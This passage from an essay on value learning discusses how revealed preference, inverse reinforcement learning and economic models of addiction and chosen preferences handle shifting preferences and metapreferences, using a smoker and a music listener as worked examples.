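# Inferring human preferences from behaviour when metapreferences shift over time

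## Preferences, metapreferences and learning from choices

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI system that infers what people want from evidence such as their behaviour, and acts accordingly. The main methods come from machine learning and from economics, which has long treated choices as evidence of preference. Both kinds of method have difficulty with change over time. People's preferences change, and so can their metapreferences, which are their views about which preferences they ought to have.

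Suppose a woman smokes at 30 but says she wishes she did not want to, and has stopped by 40. A system that has only her cigarette purchases and smoking breaks from those ten years has no record of that wish. She may have wanted cigarettes at 30 and later lost the taste for them. She may have wanted to quit all along and needed ten years to manage it. Or she may have stopped because the price tripled, and would smoke again if it fell. The purchases look the same in all three cases, but a helpful assistant that knew which was true would have treated her quite differently in each case at 30.

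### Revealed preference

The most direct way to get from choices to preferences is to define preferences by choices. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) sets out this definition in order to criticise it. Under the definition, a person who picks x and rejects y has "revealed" a preference for x over y, and her utility is a set of numbers that assigns a higher value to whatever she prefers. According to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, older utility theory began with preferences and derived choices from them, while revealed preference theory begins with choice and treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of it.

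By this definition the smoker at 30 prefers smoking, and her wish does not count because it is not a choice. Sen objects that on these terms nearly anyone, egoist or altruist, counts as maximising her own utility, provided she is consistent. Reversals are also a problem for the definition. If someone picks x over y and then y over x, the theorist has to conclude either that she is inconsistent or that her preferences are changing, and Sen points out that the more time passes between the two choices, the harder it is to tell which. The smoker's record is such a reversal, spread over ten years.

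Sen adds in a footnote, for which he thanks the philosopher Derek Parfit, that what a person does at 30 affects her lungs at 40. A theorist who relies on her choices at 30 has to value the later health of her lungs as she values it at 30, and there is no general reason to expect her to agree with that valuation at 40.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Machine learning has its own version of the idea. In ordinary reinforcement learning a programmer supplies a reward function, a numerical score over states and actions, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make it optimal, or nearly so. Nobody optimises perfectly, so researchers usually assume that people are "noisily rational": better options are likelier, but not certain. The usual formula makes the probability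 of an action proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b)), where the sum runs over all the available actions b.

Here V(a) is the reward from doing a now plus the reward the person can expect afterwards, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows, her probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the same rule but writes α for β.

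If smoking has a value of 2 and not smoking a value of 1, the chance that she smokes is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%, when β = 1. It rises to about 95% when β = 3. IRL runs this calculation in reverse. If she smoked on 95 of 100 occasions at age 30, the odds are 19 to 1. The natural logarithm of 19 is 2.94, so β times the gap between the two values must be about 2.94. The gap is therefore 2.94 if β is 1 and 0.98 if β is 3. Her choices determine only the product, so an analyst has to fix β by some other means, often by convention. In the Bayesian form that Evans and colleagues use, the analyst assigns a probability to each candidate utility function, then raises or lowers it according to how well the candidate predicts the observed choices.

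The standard method assumes one fixed reward function for the whole record. If we add 100 occasions at age 40, on none of which she smokes, she has smoked on 95 of 200 occasions, and with β = 1 the best-fitting single gap is about −0.1. This would mean that she is close to indifferent about cigarettes and has been acting more or less at random for ten years, which is not true of her at 30 or at 40. An analyst could fit a separate reward function to each age, and the fit would be far better. It would show that something changed between 30 and 40, but not what changed.

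Random noise is also a poor description of a craving, which pushes a person the same way every time. Evans and colleagues give a similar example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. They warn that a model may predict such a person well and still fail to identify what the person values. The analyst also cannot work out how rational the person is from the data alone. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note a proof that observation alone cannot reveal both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality.

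Current AI systems learn from more than choices alone. Recommender systems use clicks and viewing histories, and some have used ratings, though Franklin and colleagues report that platforms had largely dropped ratings because they predicted behaviour less well. Chatbot developers ask people to read two answers and mark the better one, then fit a reward model to many such comparisons, commonly with the two-option case of the formula above. A rating or a comparison may well capture something that a purchase does not. The smoker, for example, might give smoking a low rating even though she buys cigarettes. But if developers pool her judgements from different years into one reward function, they get the same kind of average as before.

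### Two things called metapreference

One possible solution is to look for something deeper in her that stayed the same while her smoking changed. Economists and philosophers have proposed different candidates, but both have used the word "metapreference" for theirs.

In economics, metapreferences can be understood as a ranking of basic ends. Jonsson (1996), in *On Meta-Preferences and Incomplete Preference Maps*, argues that people want goods as means to these ends, and derive their preferences for goods from "underlying meta-preferences". He takes the idea from the economist Gary Becker, whose list of basic ends includes health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence and envy. On this view, people smoke cigarettes for pleasure and perhaps company, at some harm to their health. Demand for cigarettes can collapse while the ranking of ends stays the same, which is how George Stigler and Becker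 proposed to explain changing tastes in general.

Jonsson also cautions that purchases can't reveal a consumer's complete ranking of goods, because nobody has one. With only ten goods, in quantities from zero to three, a consumer who made one comparison per second would need more than 10,000 years to compare every bundle with every other. People have to find out what goods do for them, and some purchases are experiments. A first cigarette at 17, for example, may reveal little more than curiosity.

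In philosophy, a metapreference can be understood as a preference about preferences. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or not to have some desire a second-order one. Some second-order desires are what he calls second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act. In his example, a doctor who treats addicts has a second-order desire without the matching volition, because he wants to feel the craving for the drug in order to understand his patients, but has no wish at all to take it.

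The distinction matters for the smoker, because "I wish I didn't want to" can mean that she wants to resist the craving or that she wants to be rid of it. If at 40 she still craves a cigarette every morning but doesn't smoke, she has got only the first wish, though her purchases would be the same if the craving had gone.

Frankfurt also describes three addicts with the same physical addiction. One hates it and fights it, but always loses. Another is delighted with it and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel torn between taking the drug and leaving it alone, but does not care which desire he acts on. All three take the drug, so a theorist of revealed preference who saw only that would infer the same preference for each. The smoker at 30 is most like the first addict, except that she turns out to be able to overcome her craving.

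Frankfurt does not claim that higher-order desires are wiser than lower-order ones. He allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, that they need not be moral judgements, and that people can be as conflicted and self-deceived about them as about anything else. There is no limit in principle to how many orders of desire a person can have. He thinks the series can end non-arbitrarily when someone commits herself decisively to one of her desires, because no further question then remains for her to settle.

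Three years later the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey put the idea into logical notation, in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). He treated "prefers" as a connective between propositions. That a person prefers one thing to another is itself a proposition, so it can appear inside a further preference. With S for smoking, the woman at 30 satisfies both of these:

S pref not-S

(not-S pref S) pref (S pref not-S)

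The first line ranks smoking above not smoking. The second ranks being someone who prefers not to smoke above being someone who prefers to smoke. Because the two lines rank different things, they do not contradict each other, and what she said at 30 need not be confused or insincere.

Sen came to a similar structure from moral philosophy. He wanted to account for commitment, meaning action out of concern for others even when it leaves one no better off, and proposed expressing moral judgements as "rankings of preference rankings". *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), an essay on the blog Understanding Society, gives the example of wishing to like vegetarian food more, and notes that such a wish can affect behaviour directly. Someone may order the vegetarian dish while still preferring the lamb, because she would rather be a person who orders it. A system that learns from choices could mistake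 her order for a first-order preference for vegetarian food. Sen held that identifying commitment requires introspection and discussion as well as observed choices.

In *Against Parsimony* (1985), the economist Albert Hirschman took up both Frankfurt and Sen and asked why anyone should believe in metapreferences. If a person's preferences always matched her metapreferences, the metapreferences would have no independent existence. If she always acted against her better judgement, one might doubt that the judgement was real. Hirschman found his evidence in people who, after a struggle, change their behaviour to match their metapreferences. He distinguished this from an ordinary change of taste, which involves no reflection. The smoker looks like one of his cases, though she may not be if the price did triple.

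From here on, "underlying preference" means the economist's ranking of ends, and "metapreference" means only the philosopher's preference about preferences. Either can change while the other stays the same. Suppose the woman ranks health, pleasure and the good opinion of people close to her in the same way at 30 and at 40. At 30 she wished she did not want cigarettes because her husband hated them. By 40 they have divorced, and she has given up smoking because her new flat is up five flights of stairs. She no longer has any view about the craving, so she has lost the metapreference although her underlying preference is unchanged. Suppose instead that she wished just as firmly at both ages not to want cigarettes, but put pleasure above health at 30 and health first at 40. In that case only her underlying preference has changed.

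Franklin and colleagues add a third kind of preference, the preference-change preference, which is about how one's preferences change. The smoker might welcome losing the craving through her own effort but object to losing it through an advertisement that influenced her without her noticing, even if she ended up wanting the same things either way.

### Why her behaviour might have changed

At least five things could turn a smoker of 30 into a non-smoker of 40:

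- Her circumstances changed. Cigarettes became dearer, or her employer banned smoking on the premises. Put her back in the old conditions and she would smoke.
- She learned something. It may have been a fact about lungs, or it may have been a skill, such as getting through a party without a cigarette.
- Her first-order preference changed. With prices and beliefs as before, she now likes not smoking better. If she had hoped for this since she was 30, it is a change that a fixed metapreference approves.
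- Her metapreference changed. At 30 she wished the craving away, but she also rather enjoyed being a person with a vice, and the two wishes held each other in check. Then the second one died, and she set to work on the craving.
- She stopped making a mistake that she used to make.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes preference changes that come from changed beliefs from changes in what a person basically values. A man who stops believing that fluoride prevents cavities may switch toothpaste while caring just as much about avoiding cavities. The distinction is clear enough in theory, but in practice the causes of a change can be mixed. A woman whose metapreference against smoking has strengthened may change her circumstances by taking a route home that avoids the tobacconist, and after a year she may have lost her taste for tobacco.

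The mistake that matters most for smoking is present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever is immediate, so that a person reverses her own plans when the moment comes. Evans and colleagues give the standard example of someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. One formula that produces this pattern divides the value of a reward by one plus the delay in days. Today, the $110 is worth 110/32, or 3.44, and the $100 is worth 100/31, or 3.23. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2, or 55.

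Present bias and a conflict between preference and metapreference can each occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because a smoker who always plans to quit on Monday may have either or both. Frankfurt's wanton, who has no opinion about his own desires, could still break every plan he made. A woman could smoke exactly as much as she planned to, year after year, and still wish she did not want to smoke.

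Let R(t) and M(t) be the woman's first-order preferences and her metapreference at age t. Her metapreference is stable if M(30) = M(40), even if R has changed; otherwise it has shifted. The system observes only her choices, not R or M, and those choices also depend on her circumstances, on what she knows and can do, and on her planner (the rule, rational or flawed, that turns what she wants into what she does). The first question is what evidence, and what assumptions about the planner, would let the system tell a stable metapreference from one that has shifted. If it has shifted, the second question is whether anything else about her stayed fixed that the system could serve instead.

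## How economists explain changing tastes with a stable utility function

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat underlying preferences as fixed over a lifetime and much the same in everyone. They take the Latin title, "there is no disputing about tastes", to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which nobody argues about because they will still be there next year and are the same for everybody. People usually take the saying as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be about taste. An economist who accepts Stigler and Becker's view can't explain why a smoker quit by saying that she stopped liking cigarettes. The economist has to find a change in her prices or income, but may define both terms very broadly.

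### Music appreciation

In the textbook theory, a household gets utility from the goods it buys. In Stigler and Becker's version, it gets utility from things it makes for itself, which they call commodities:

U = U(Z₁, ..., Zₘ), where each Z = f(goods, time, human capital, other inputs)

A dinner with friends, for example, takes food, an evening and some ability to cook. No shop sells it, so it has no market price, but it has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit. The shadow price falls if the cook improves, even if food prices stay the same.

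Their main example is someone who hears good music and comes to want more of it. The economist Alfred Marshall had put this down to an alteration in the person's tastes. Stigler and Becker write her utility as U(M, Z) and never change U. In their notation M stands for music appreciation (not metapreference) and Z for everything else. She produces appreciation from hours of listening, t, and "music capital", S, which is the training and experience that help her get something out of an hour:

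M = M(t, S)

More hours give more appreciation, and more capital makes each hour more productive. Capital grows with past listening and with education. An experienced listener therefore gets appreciation more cheaply than a novice and consumes more of it, much as she might eat more strawberries in June. The shadow price is:

price of appreciation = w/MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour of her time, MP is the extra appreciation that one more hour produces, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save her later by adding to her skill. As her skill grows, MP rises and the price tends to fall. A shrinks towards zero as she gets older because she has fewer years left to use the skill, so the price may rise again late in life. Stigler and Becker therefore expect people's apparent addiction to music to be stronger when they are young.

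### Heroin and advertising

The signs reverse for a harmful addiction. Stigler and Becker's example is the euphoria that a user produces from heroin. Each bout of euphoria uses up some of her "euphoric capital", so the next dose produces less euphoria and the shadow price of euphoria rises. She then consumes less euphoria but may well use more heroin. Suppose a dose gives 10 units of euphoria to a new user and 5 to an experienced one. A user who cuts back from 10 units to 8 as she gains experience will go from one dose to 1.6. Her heroin use rises in this way when her demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that she doesn't cut back much when its shadow price rises. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, whereas people usually suppose that the addiction causes the inelastic demand.

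Stigler and Becker treat advertising in the same way. An advertisement persuades a consumer, rightly or wrongly, that a product yields more of some commodity, such as social distinction, and so lowers the price of that commodity as she sees it. If a girl of 17 takes up a brand of cigarettes because the advertisements make it look sophisticated, then on their account her tastes are the same as before, and she has bought sophistication at what looked like a good price. This leaves little room for preference-change preferences. She might later resent the advertisement for making her want cigarettes, but on this account she could complain only that it had misinformed her.

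### Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, developed the heroin example into a full theory. A person's utility at time t is

u(y(t), c(t), S(t))

where c is the addictive good, y is everything else, and S is the stock left by past consumption of c. Becker later used the term "extended utility function" for a function of this kind, which takes in the stocks a person has built up as well as the goods she consumes today. The extended function stays the same for life. Her ranking of c and y alone depends on S, and shifts whenever S does.

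The stock S grows with consumption c and wears off at a rate δ, so in the simplest case its rate of change is c − δS. She discounts the future at a rate σ and chooses the plan that gives her the most utility over her life. The full price of a cigarette to her is its shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do later.

Becker and Murphy count a person as potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. A larger stock makes the next cigarette more appealing, but it also adds to the future harm from smoking it. Near a steady level of consumption, the appeal wins if

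(σ + 2δ) × α_cS > −α_SS

where α_cS measures how much a larger stock adds to the appeal of the next cigarette, and −α_SS measures how quickly the harm from the stock mounts as it grows. Since σ is on the left, people who care less about the future are likelier to become addicted to harmful things.

When the addiction is strong enough, her smoking climbs if it is above a certain threshold and otherwise falls to nothing. A bad year can push someone over the threshold for good. Becker and Murphy suggest this happened to some soldiers who took up drugs in Vietnam, though most stopped after they came home. They also argue that people have to end strong addictions abruptly, because each cut in consumption has such a large effect on what they want next.

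A rational addict can regret her stock because it lowers her utility, and she would welcome a treatment that got rid of it. The woman who says at 30 that she wishes she did not want to smoke may mean only this. If so, she is judging her stock by the same utility function that makes her light the next cigarette, and does not think she ought to have a different one. Becker and Murphy reject accounts in which two personalities struggle for control of the addict. In their model she follows one consistent plan, and would be even unhappier if someone stopped her from smoking.

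### Can behaviour separate skill from taste?

Suppose a woman has T free hours a week, spends t of them on music, and has the utility

2√(St) + (T − t)

An extra hour of music adds √(S/t) to her utility, and an extra hour of anything else adds 1. If she is myopic, meaning she thinks only about the present, she stops listening when the two are equal, at t = S. With music capital of 1, 2 and 4 in successive years, she listens for 1, 2 and 4 hours a week.

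Suppose instead that skill makes no difference to a man, but his taste for music, a, changes over time. His utility is 2a√t + (T − t), and he listens for a² hours. If a goes from 1 to 1.41 to 2, he also listens for 1, 2 and 4 hours. The two formulas are identical whenever a² = S, so a change in the current price of music would not distinguish him from her either. If an hour of music required giving up p hours' worth of other things, she would listen for S/p² hours and he would listen for a²/p².

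The two behave differently if she looks ahead and he does not. Suppose that there are two years, that she starts with S = 1, and that each weekly hour of music in the first year adds half a unit to her capital in the second. In the second year she will listen for S hours a week and have a utility of T + S, so each unit of capital will add one unit of utility. Each hour of music in the first year therefore adds 1/2 to her utility in the second, and she keeps listening until √(1/t) has fallen to 1/2, which happens at 4 hours. The man, with a = 1, listens for one hour. In the second year her capital is 3 and she listens for 3 hours. Her appreciation, √(St), has risen from 2 to 3 although she spends less time on music, a pattern that Stigler and Becker allow for.

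Suppose she hears during the first year that music will cost twice as much in the second. Capital will then be worth only half as much to her, so she cuts her listening at once, from 4 hours to about 1.8. The man doesn't change his listening until the price goes up.

But suppose the man's taste grows because he listens, at the same rate as her skill, and that he knows this and cares about the pleasure his later taste will give him. Then he too would listen for 4 hours, and would cut back to 1.8 on the same news. Investment and reactions to announced prices can therefore show that someone foresees how listening will change him, but not whether it will change his skill or his taste.

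### The tests on cigarettes and milk

Becker and Murphy thought the reaction to expected future prices was a major way to tell rational addiction from myopic habit. If a smoker expects cigarettes to be more expensive next year, she should smoke less this year so that she starts next year with a smaller stock. For some indirect evidence that smokers look ahead, they cited an estimate that cigarette consumption per head was 34% lower 11 years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking. Becker and Murphy thought that most smokers, if myopic, would have ignored the report.

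Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested the prediction on cigarette sales in the American states between 1955 and 1985. They estimated how each year's consumption depends on that year's price and on consumption in the years before and after, which they predicted from past and future prices and taxes. Future consumption affected current consumption, as the theory implies. They also found that demand was almost twice as responsive to price in the long run as in the short run.

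Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, repeated the analysis with data up to 1997 and found the same pattern. But when they allowed each state its own trend, the estimated effect of future prices became smaller than its standard error, and the effect of future taxes changed sign. They also doubted that smokers could have foreseen tax changes, because legislatures had enacted only 8 of the 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year in advance.

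The usual test for rational addiction produced a more embarrassing result in 2004, when Auld and Grootendorst applied it to ordinary foods in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive, and milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes. Their simulations showed that the test is likely to find rational addiction where there is none whenever consumption is similar from one year to the next. A country that drinks a lot of milk this year will probably drink a lot next year, and in a regression that uses next year's consumption to explain this year's, that correlation can look like planning.

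Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, went back to the same Canadian data with a different equation, which leaves out next year's consumption and includes next year's price. Their estimates, with standard errors in brackets, were:

| | Last year's consumption | This year's price | Next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 (0.100) | −0.093 (0.045) | −0.140 (0.015) |
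| Milk | 0.772 (0.160) | −0.478 (0.175) | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 (0.088) | −0.087 (0.052) | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 (0.134) | −0.634 (0.142) | 0.136 (0.120) |

Egg consumption is nearly as persistent as cigarette consumption, so persistence is not a sign of addiction. Only cigarette consumption shows a clear response to next year's price. This defends the theory against the milk result, but the data are annual figures for a single country, and the estimate for milk is about 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it is not strong evidence that milk drinkers ignore the future. Gruber and Koszegi had also pointed out that governments and tobacco companies may raise prices because smoking is falling. This would make the estimated effect of next year's price negative even if no smoker looked ahead.

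Gruber and Koszegi's own test avoids most of these problems. They looked at smoking in the months between a state enacting a cigarette tax rise and the rise taking effect. Sales figures couldn't measure this, because people stock up before a rise. When California announced in November 1988 that its tax would go from 10 to 35 cents in January, sales jumped from 6.68 packs per person in November to 8.71 in December. They instead used American birth records, which covered about 4 million births a year and had included the mother's smoking since 1989. Mothers smoked less after a state enacted a rise but before it took effect, and the result held when the analysis allowed each state its own trend. New mothers are not typical smokers, but this is much better evidence that smokers look ahead.

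Gruber and Koszegi show that smokers with present bias, who would keep putting off quitting, would also smoke less when a tax rise is announced. Such a response is therefore not evidence that smokers follow a consistent plan. Gruber and Koszegi can't tell from their data whether smokers are present-biased or consistent, as in Becker and Murphy's model, but they suspect that many are present-biased. Among American high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking in five years, but only 31% of those had stopped by then. If smokers are consistent, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm they do to other people, but if they are present-biased, Gruber and Koszegi estimate that the best tax is at least a dollar a pack higher.

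### Stability as a method

None of these tests could show that underlying preferences are stable. Stigler and Becker said that their thesis could not be proved directly. They wanted economists to choose between fixed and changing tastes by asking which assumption produced more useful results. They called changing tastes a "convenient crutch" for an analysis that has got stuck. A researcher who may not answer "her tastes changed" has to keep looking for a cause. This is a respectable reason for an economist to assume stability when studying the demand for cigarettes, but it gives an assistant very little reason to believe that one particular woman ranks health and pleasure at 40 as she did at 30.

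Critics can also object that hidden capital will explain anything. In the music example, an analyst who is free to choose S can fit any record by setting S equal to the hours she listened each year, and can then declare that her tastes never changed. Stigler and Becker make the same charge against changing tastes, which they say offer "endless degrees of freedom". In their theory, capital affects behaviour only through prices and incomes, so the usual laws of demand still apply. The analyst must also explain how the capital built up. If each hour of listening adds one unit of capital and none wears off, a myopic listener who starts with one unit must listen for 1, 2, 4 and then 8 hours, so a record of 1, 2, 4 and 3 would count against the theory.

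This is a good reply as long as the economist sticks to one rule for how the capital stock S grows, but Becker and Murphy relaxed theirs. Under their original rule, every teenager who had never smoked would have a stock of zero. They found this unattractive, so they added a term for events that change the stock directly, such as stress or peer pressure. The theory is still testable if the economist can observe those events, but otherwise he is close to choosing S freely again.

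The predictions have also changed. Stigler and Becker expected a tax on a harmfully addictive good to have a relatively small effect on addicts' use of it. Becker and Murphy concluded that stronger addiction tends to make the long-run effect of a permanent price change larger. The claims may be compatible, since only the second is explicitly about the long run. Both papers assume fixed tastes, so the difference between their predictions must come from their other assumptions.

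In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley examines how much preference change a theory with fixed tastes can account for by comparing three models. In classical conditioning, only a person's information changes. In Jeffrey conditioning, her prior beliefs can change too. In generalised conditioning, her fundamental desires can also change, so Becker's thesis no longer holds.

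Suppose the smoker reads that cigarettes damage the lungs, and quits because she has always wanted healthy lungs. Classical conditioning is enough to model this change. If she had read similar reports before but now has more faith in doctors, her prior beliefs have changed and the case needs Jeffrey conditioning. If she has a child and starts to care more about living to 80, it is natural to say that a fundamental desire has changed. A follower of Becker could still insist that the child has made her later years more productive of something she wanted all along, and it is hard to see what behaviour would prove him wrong. Franz Dietrich and Christian List oppose this kind of explanation in *A model of non-informational preference change* (2011). They argue that models based on information alone miss the changes that come from experience. In their model, preferences can change when different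 features of the options start to matter to a person, as the smell of smoke on a baby's clothes might.

### What a value learner gains and has to assume

Becker's approach would let an IRL system use one fixed reward function, r(c, S), for the woman who smokes at 30 but not at 40, instead of averaging her preferences at the two ages. The system would include S in the state, along with prices and surroundings. Her change in taste then becomes a change of state, and her choices at both ages count as evidence about the same function. The system could also predict wants that a person does not have yet. For example, it might infer that somebody who goes to concerts for a year will be keener on music by the end of it.

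In return, the system has to assume a rule for how S grows and fades, because nobody observes S directly. It also has to assume something about how far ahead she looks, and an error here can be serious. Take the utility from the music example and subtract 2S:

2√(St) + (T − t) − 2S

A myopic person can do nothing about today's S, so she still listens for S hours. But her utility is now T − S instead of T + S, so every increase in S leaves her worse off. The same record of 1, 2 and 4 hours fits both a woman learning to love music and one with a worsening habit. A system could not determine from the hours alone whether to encourage her. It would need other evidence, such as whether she would pay to be rid of S.

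Finally, the system has to assume that r itself stays fixed. If the smoker quit because she no longer enjoyed being a person with a vice, her metapreference has shifted, and r(c, S) has no term for that. The system could still find a path for S that fits her cigarette purchases, but it would then attribute her quitting to a fading addiction rather than a change of mind.

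## Models in which people choose their future preferences

In Becker's theory the utility function is fixed, so nobody chooses a preference. *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice* (Hayashi, 2024) begins with a wish that seems to require more than a fixed utility function: "I want to acquire taste for complex music." A woman who doesn't like complex music now would consider future evenings spent on it a waste, so her paying for lessons would be odd, but if she already likes it, she has no taste to acquire. The same puzzle arises when someone wants to become more patient, since an impatient person will think that her patient future self saves too much.

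Stigler and Becker would say that someone who listens to music to acquire a taste for it is investing in music capital, and that appreciation was in her utility function all along. Hayashi grants that in any model of consistent planning, some initial preference must determine everything that follows. He objects that earlier models reduced the change in preferences to a link between consumption at different dates, so that listening today makes listening tomorrow more enjoyable. In his own model, she judges that she will be happier once she has the taste, and she cares about her later self much as a parent cares about a child.

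### Ranking lives together with tastes

Time in the model runs from period 0 to a final period T. In the final period she only ranks things to consume. In every earlier period she ranks triples:

(c, z′, θ′)

Here c is what she consumes now, z′ is the course of her life from the next period on, and θ′ is the preference she chooses for her next self. Hayashi calls her ranking of triples of c, z′ and θ′ a meta-preference. This ranking includes her metapreference, which ranks values of θ′, but also her ordinary taste for c. Until the final period, θ′ is itself a ranking of triples, so by choosing it she also chooses her next self's metapreference.

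Hayashi imposes two axioms:

- **Current consumption separability.** What she consumes now makes no difference to how she ranks pairs of z′ and θ′.
- **Dynamic consistency.** Once θ′ is given, she ranks the possible lives from the next period on exactly as her next self will.

He proves that her ranking then has a utility function of the form

U(c, z′, θ′) = W(c, φ(U′(z′)))

U′ is the next self's utility function, φ converts the next self's utility into terms that the present self uses, and W combines the result with the value of present consumption. The present self always values more utility for the next self. But φ depends on both the present preference and the one passed on to the next self, so the present self can give a music lover's happiness more weight than a gambler's.

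Suppose that W adds its two parts and φ changes nothing. If she has no taste for music next year, she will value a quiet evening at 5 and a concert at 2. If she has become a music lover, she will value the concert at 9. She will therefore give up as much as 4 units of present enjoyment to acquire the taste, the difference between the concert at 9 and the quiet evening at 5, even if she doesn't like concerts now.

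Hayashi's axioms allow for a smoker who wishes to be rid of her craving, but not one who wishes to resist it. If she passes on a preference for smoking to her next self, dynamic consistency requires her to agree now that her next self should smoke. In earlier work with Norio Takeoka, Hayashi treated this kind of tension as a problem of self-control, in which a person thinks she ought to change her tastes but is tempted to keep them.

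The separability axiom fits poorly with preferences about how one's own preferences change. Someone might welcome a love of music acquired through study, but would rather stay as she is than acquire it by hypnosis. If we count study and hypnosis as present consumption, her ranking of future tastes depends on what she consumes today, which violates the axiom.

### What an observer can't separate

Hayashi points out that an observer cannot separate the scale of the later self's utility from the present self's evaluation of the later preference. Suppose two women will each give up 4 units of present enjoyment to acquire a love of music. One expects concerts to be worth 9 to her and counts this in full. The other expects them to be worth 18 but counts this at half, because she finds music lovers faintly ridiculous, so φ(18) = 9. Both women behave the same way, paying the same for lessons and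 then going to the same concerts.

Only the second person thinks poorly of the preference she is choosing. Her low opinion is a metapreference in Frankfurt's sense. The model can represent it in φ, but her choices don't reveal it, because the analyst can double U′ and halve φ, or do the reverse, without changing any prediction. For simplicity, both of Hayashi's applications assume that φ leaves utility unchanged, which attributes the whole effect to expected enjoyment.

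### Investing in patience

One application follows Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan, who proposed in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (1997) that people spend effort on making the future count for more. Hayashi writes the problem as

V(a, θ) = max [u(c) + θ × V(a′, θ′)]

where a is her wealth and θ is the weight she gives to the next period. Hayashi treats θ as "patience capital". She chooses present consumption, next period's wealth and next period's patience from the combinations available to her, and more patience usually means less consumption now.

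Suppose she will get 1 unit of utility in every future period. A self with θ fixed at 0.9 values this stream of utility at 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and a self with θ fixed at 0.95 values it at 20. If her present θ is 0.9, she will give up as much as 0.9 × (20 − 10) = 9 units of utility today to make her future self more patient, even though her later consumption will be the same either way.

The result depends on where utility has its zero. If each period is worth −1 instead of 1, the two lives are worth −10 and −20, and she will pay to become less patient. If θ is fixed, subtracting 2 from the utility of every period changes none of her choices, so her past saving cannot show which zero is right. A theorist who predicts that people will invest in patience must therefore assume that life has positive utility.

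Hayashi found earlier that wealth and patience can reinforce each other. A person who starts with enough of both invests in patience, saves more as a result, and then invests in patience again. A person who starts below a certain boundary lets both decline. Two people with equal patience but different wealth could start on opposite sides of the boundary and end up with very different attitudes to saving, even though the same function V describes both.

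The other application is to taste. The person gets utility v(θ, x) from a quantity x of some special good, where θ is now her "taste capital", and she can give up other goods to raise θ. This lets Hayashi measure a taste by the amount of other goods the person gives up for it. Becker and Murphy put the effect of past listening into the utility function, whereas Hayashi puts it into the set of options, so that past listening reduces how much she must give up to acquire the taste. But once φ has dropped out, the model no longer represents her wish to be a different sort of person. θ enters her utility in much the same way as Becker and Murphy's stock S, and one could describe her equally well as having a fixed extended utility function.

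### Mindset flexibility

Hayashi assumes that successive selves agree. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, let them disagree. In their theory people adopt worldviews, which shape how they judge their experiences. A person deciding which worldview to hold next evaluates each future experience both by the worldview she would then hold and by the one she holds now. "Mindset flexibility" is the trait that sets the weights:

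value = (1 − λ) × (value by the later worldview) + λ × (value by the present worldview)

A higher λ means less flexibility. At λ = 1 she judges everything by her present worldview and has no reason to change it. At λ = 0 she adopts whichever worldview would give her the most enjoyment from the activity she would then like best, even if she thinks little of that activity now.

The concert can serve as an example again, with a value added for how the music lover would feel about staying at home:

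| | Quiet evening | Concert |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lover of music | 5 | 2 |
| Music lover | 3 | 9 |

If the non-lover keeps her worldview, she stays at home and gets 5. If she becomes a music lover, she will go to concerts, each worth 9(1 − λ) + 2λ = 9 − 7λ to her when she decides. She therefore becomes a music lover if 9 − 7λ is more than 5, or λ is below 4/7 (about 0.57). For example, she does so at λ = 0.5, where a concert is worth 5.5, but not at λ = 0.6, where it is worth 4.8.

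Another woman with λ = 0.3 might also turn it down, because she thinks she would value concerts at only 6 even as a music lover. For her, adoption is again worth 4.8 (0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2). Both women stay at home every evening, but an assistant has reason to treat them differently. If the second woman has underestimated the pleasure, hearing from people who once shared her tastes might change her mind. The first already expects great pleasure, but gives it little weight because she doesn't care for concerts now.

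Such underestimates are plausible. *HorizonBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that must keep up with changing preferences, draws on a 2003 finding that people expect their future tastes to resemble their present ones more than they turn out to. Economists call this projection bias.

Observing music lovers' choices would not determine these utilities either. Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, stresses that the theory needs utility levels comparable across worldviews. If we add 1 to both of the music lover's values, making them 4 and 10, she still prefers concerts by the same margin, but the non-lover now adopts the taste at any λ below 5/8 instead of 4/7.

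### Moving by stages

People in this theory can also hold mixed worldviews, in which case they value each activity at the weighted average of its values under the component worldviews. Mixing doesn't help the non-lover in the table above. Bernheim and colleagues prove that in such a case she either changes completely in one step or never changes.

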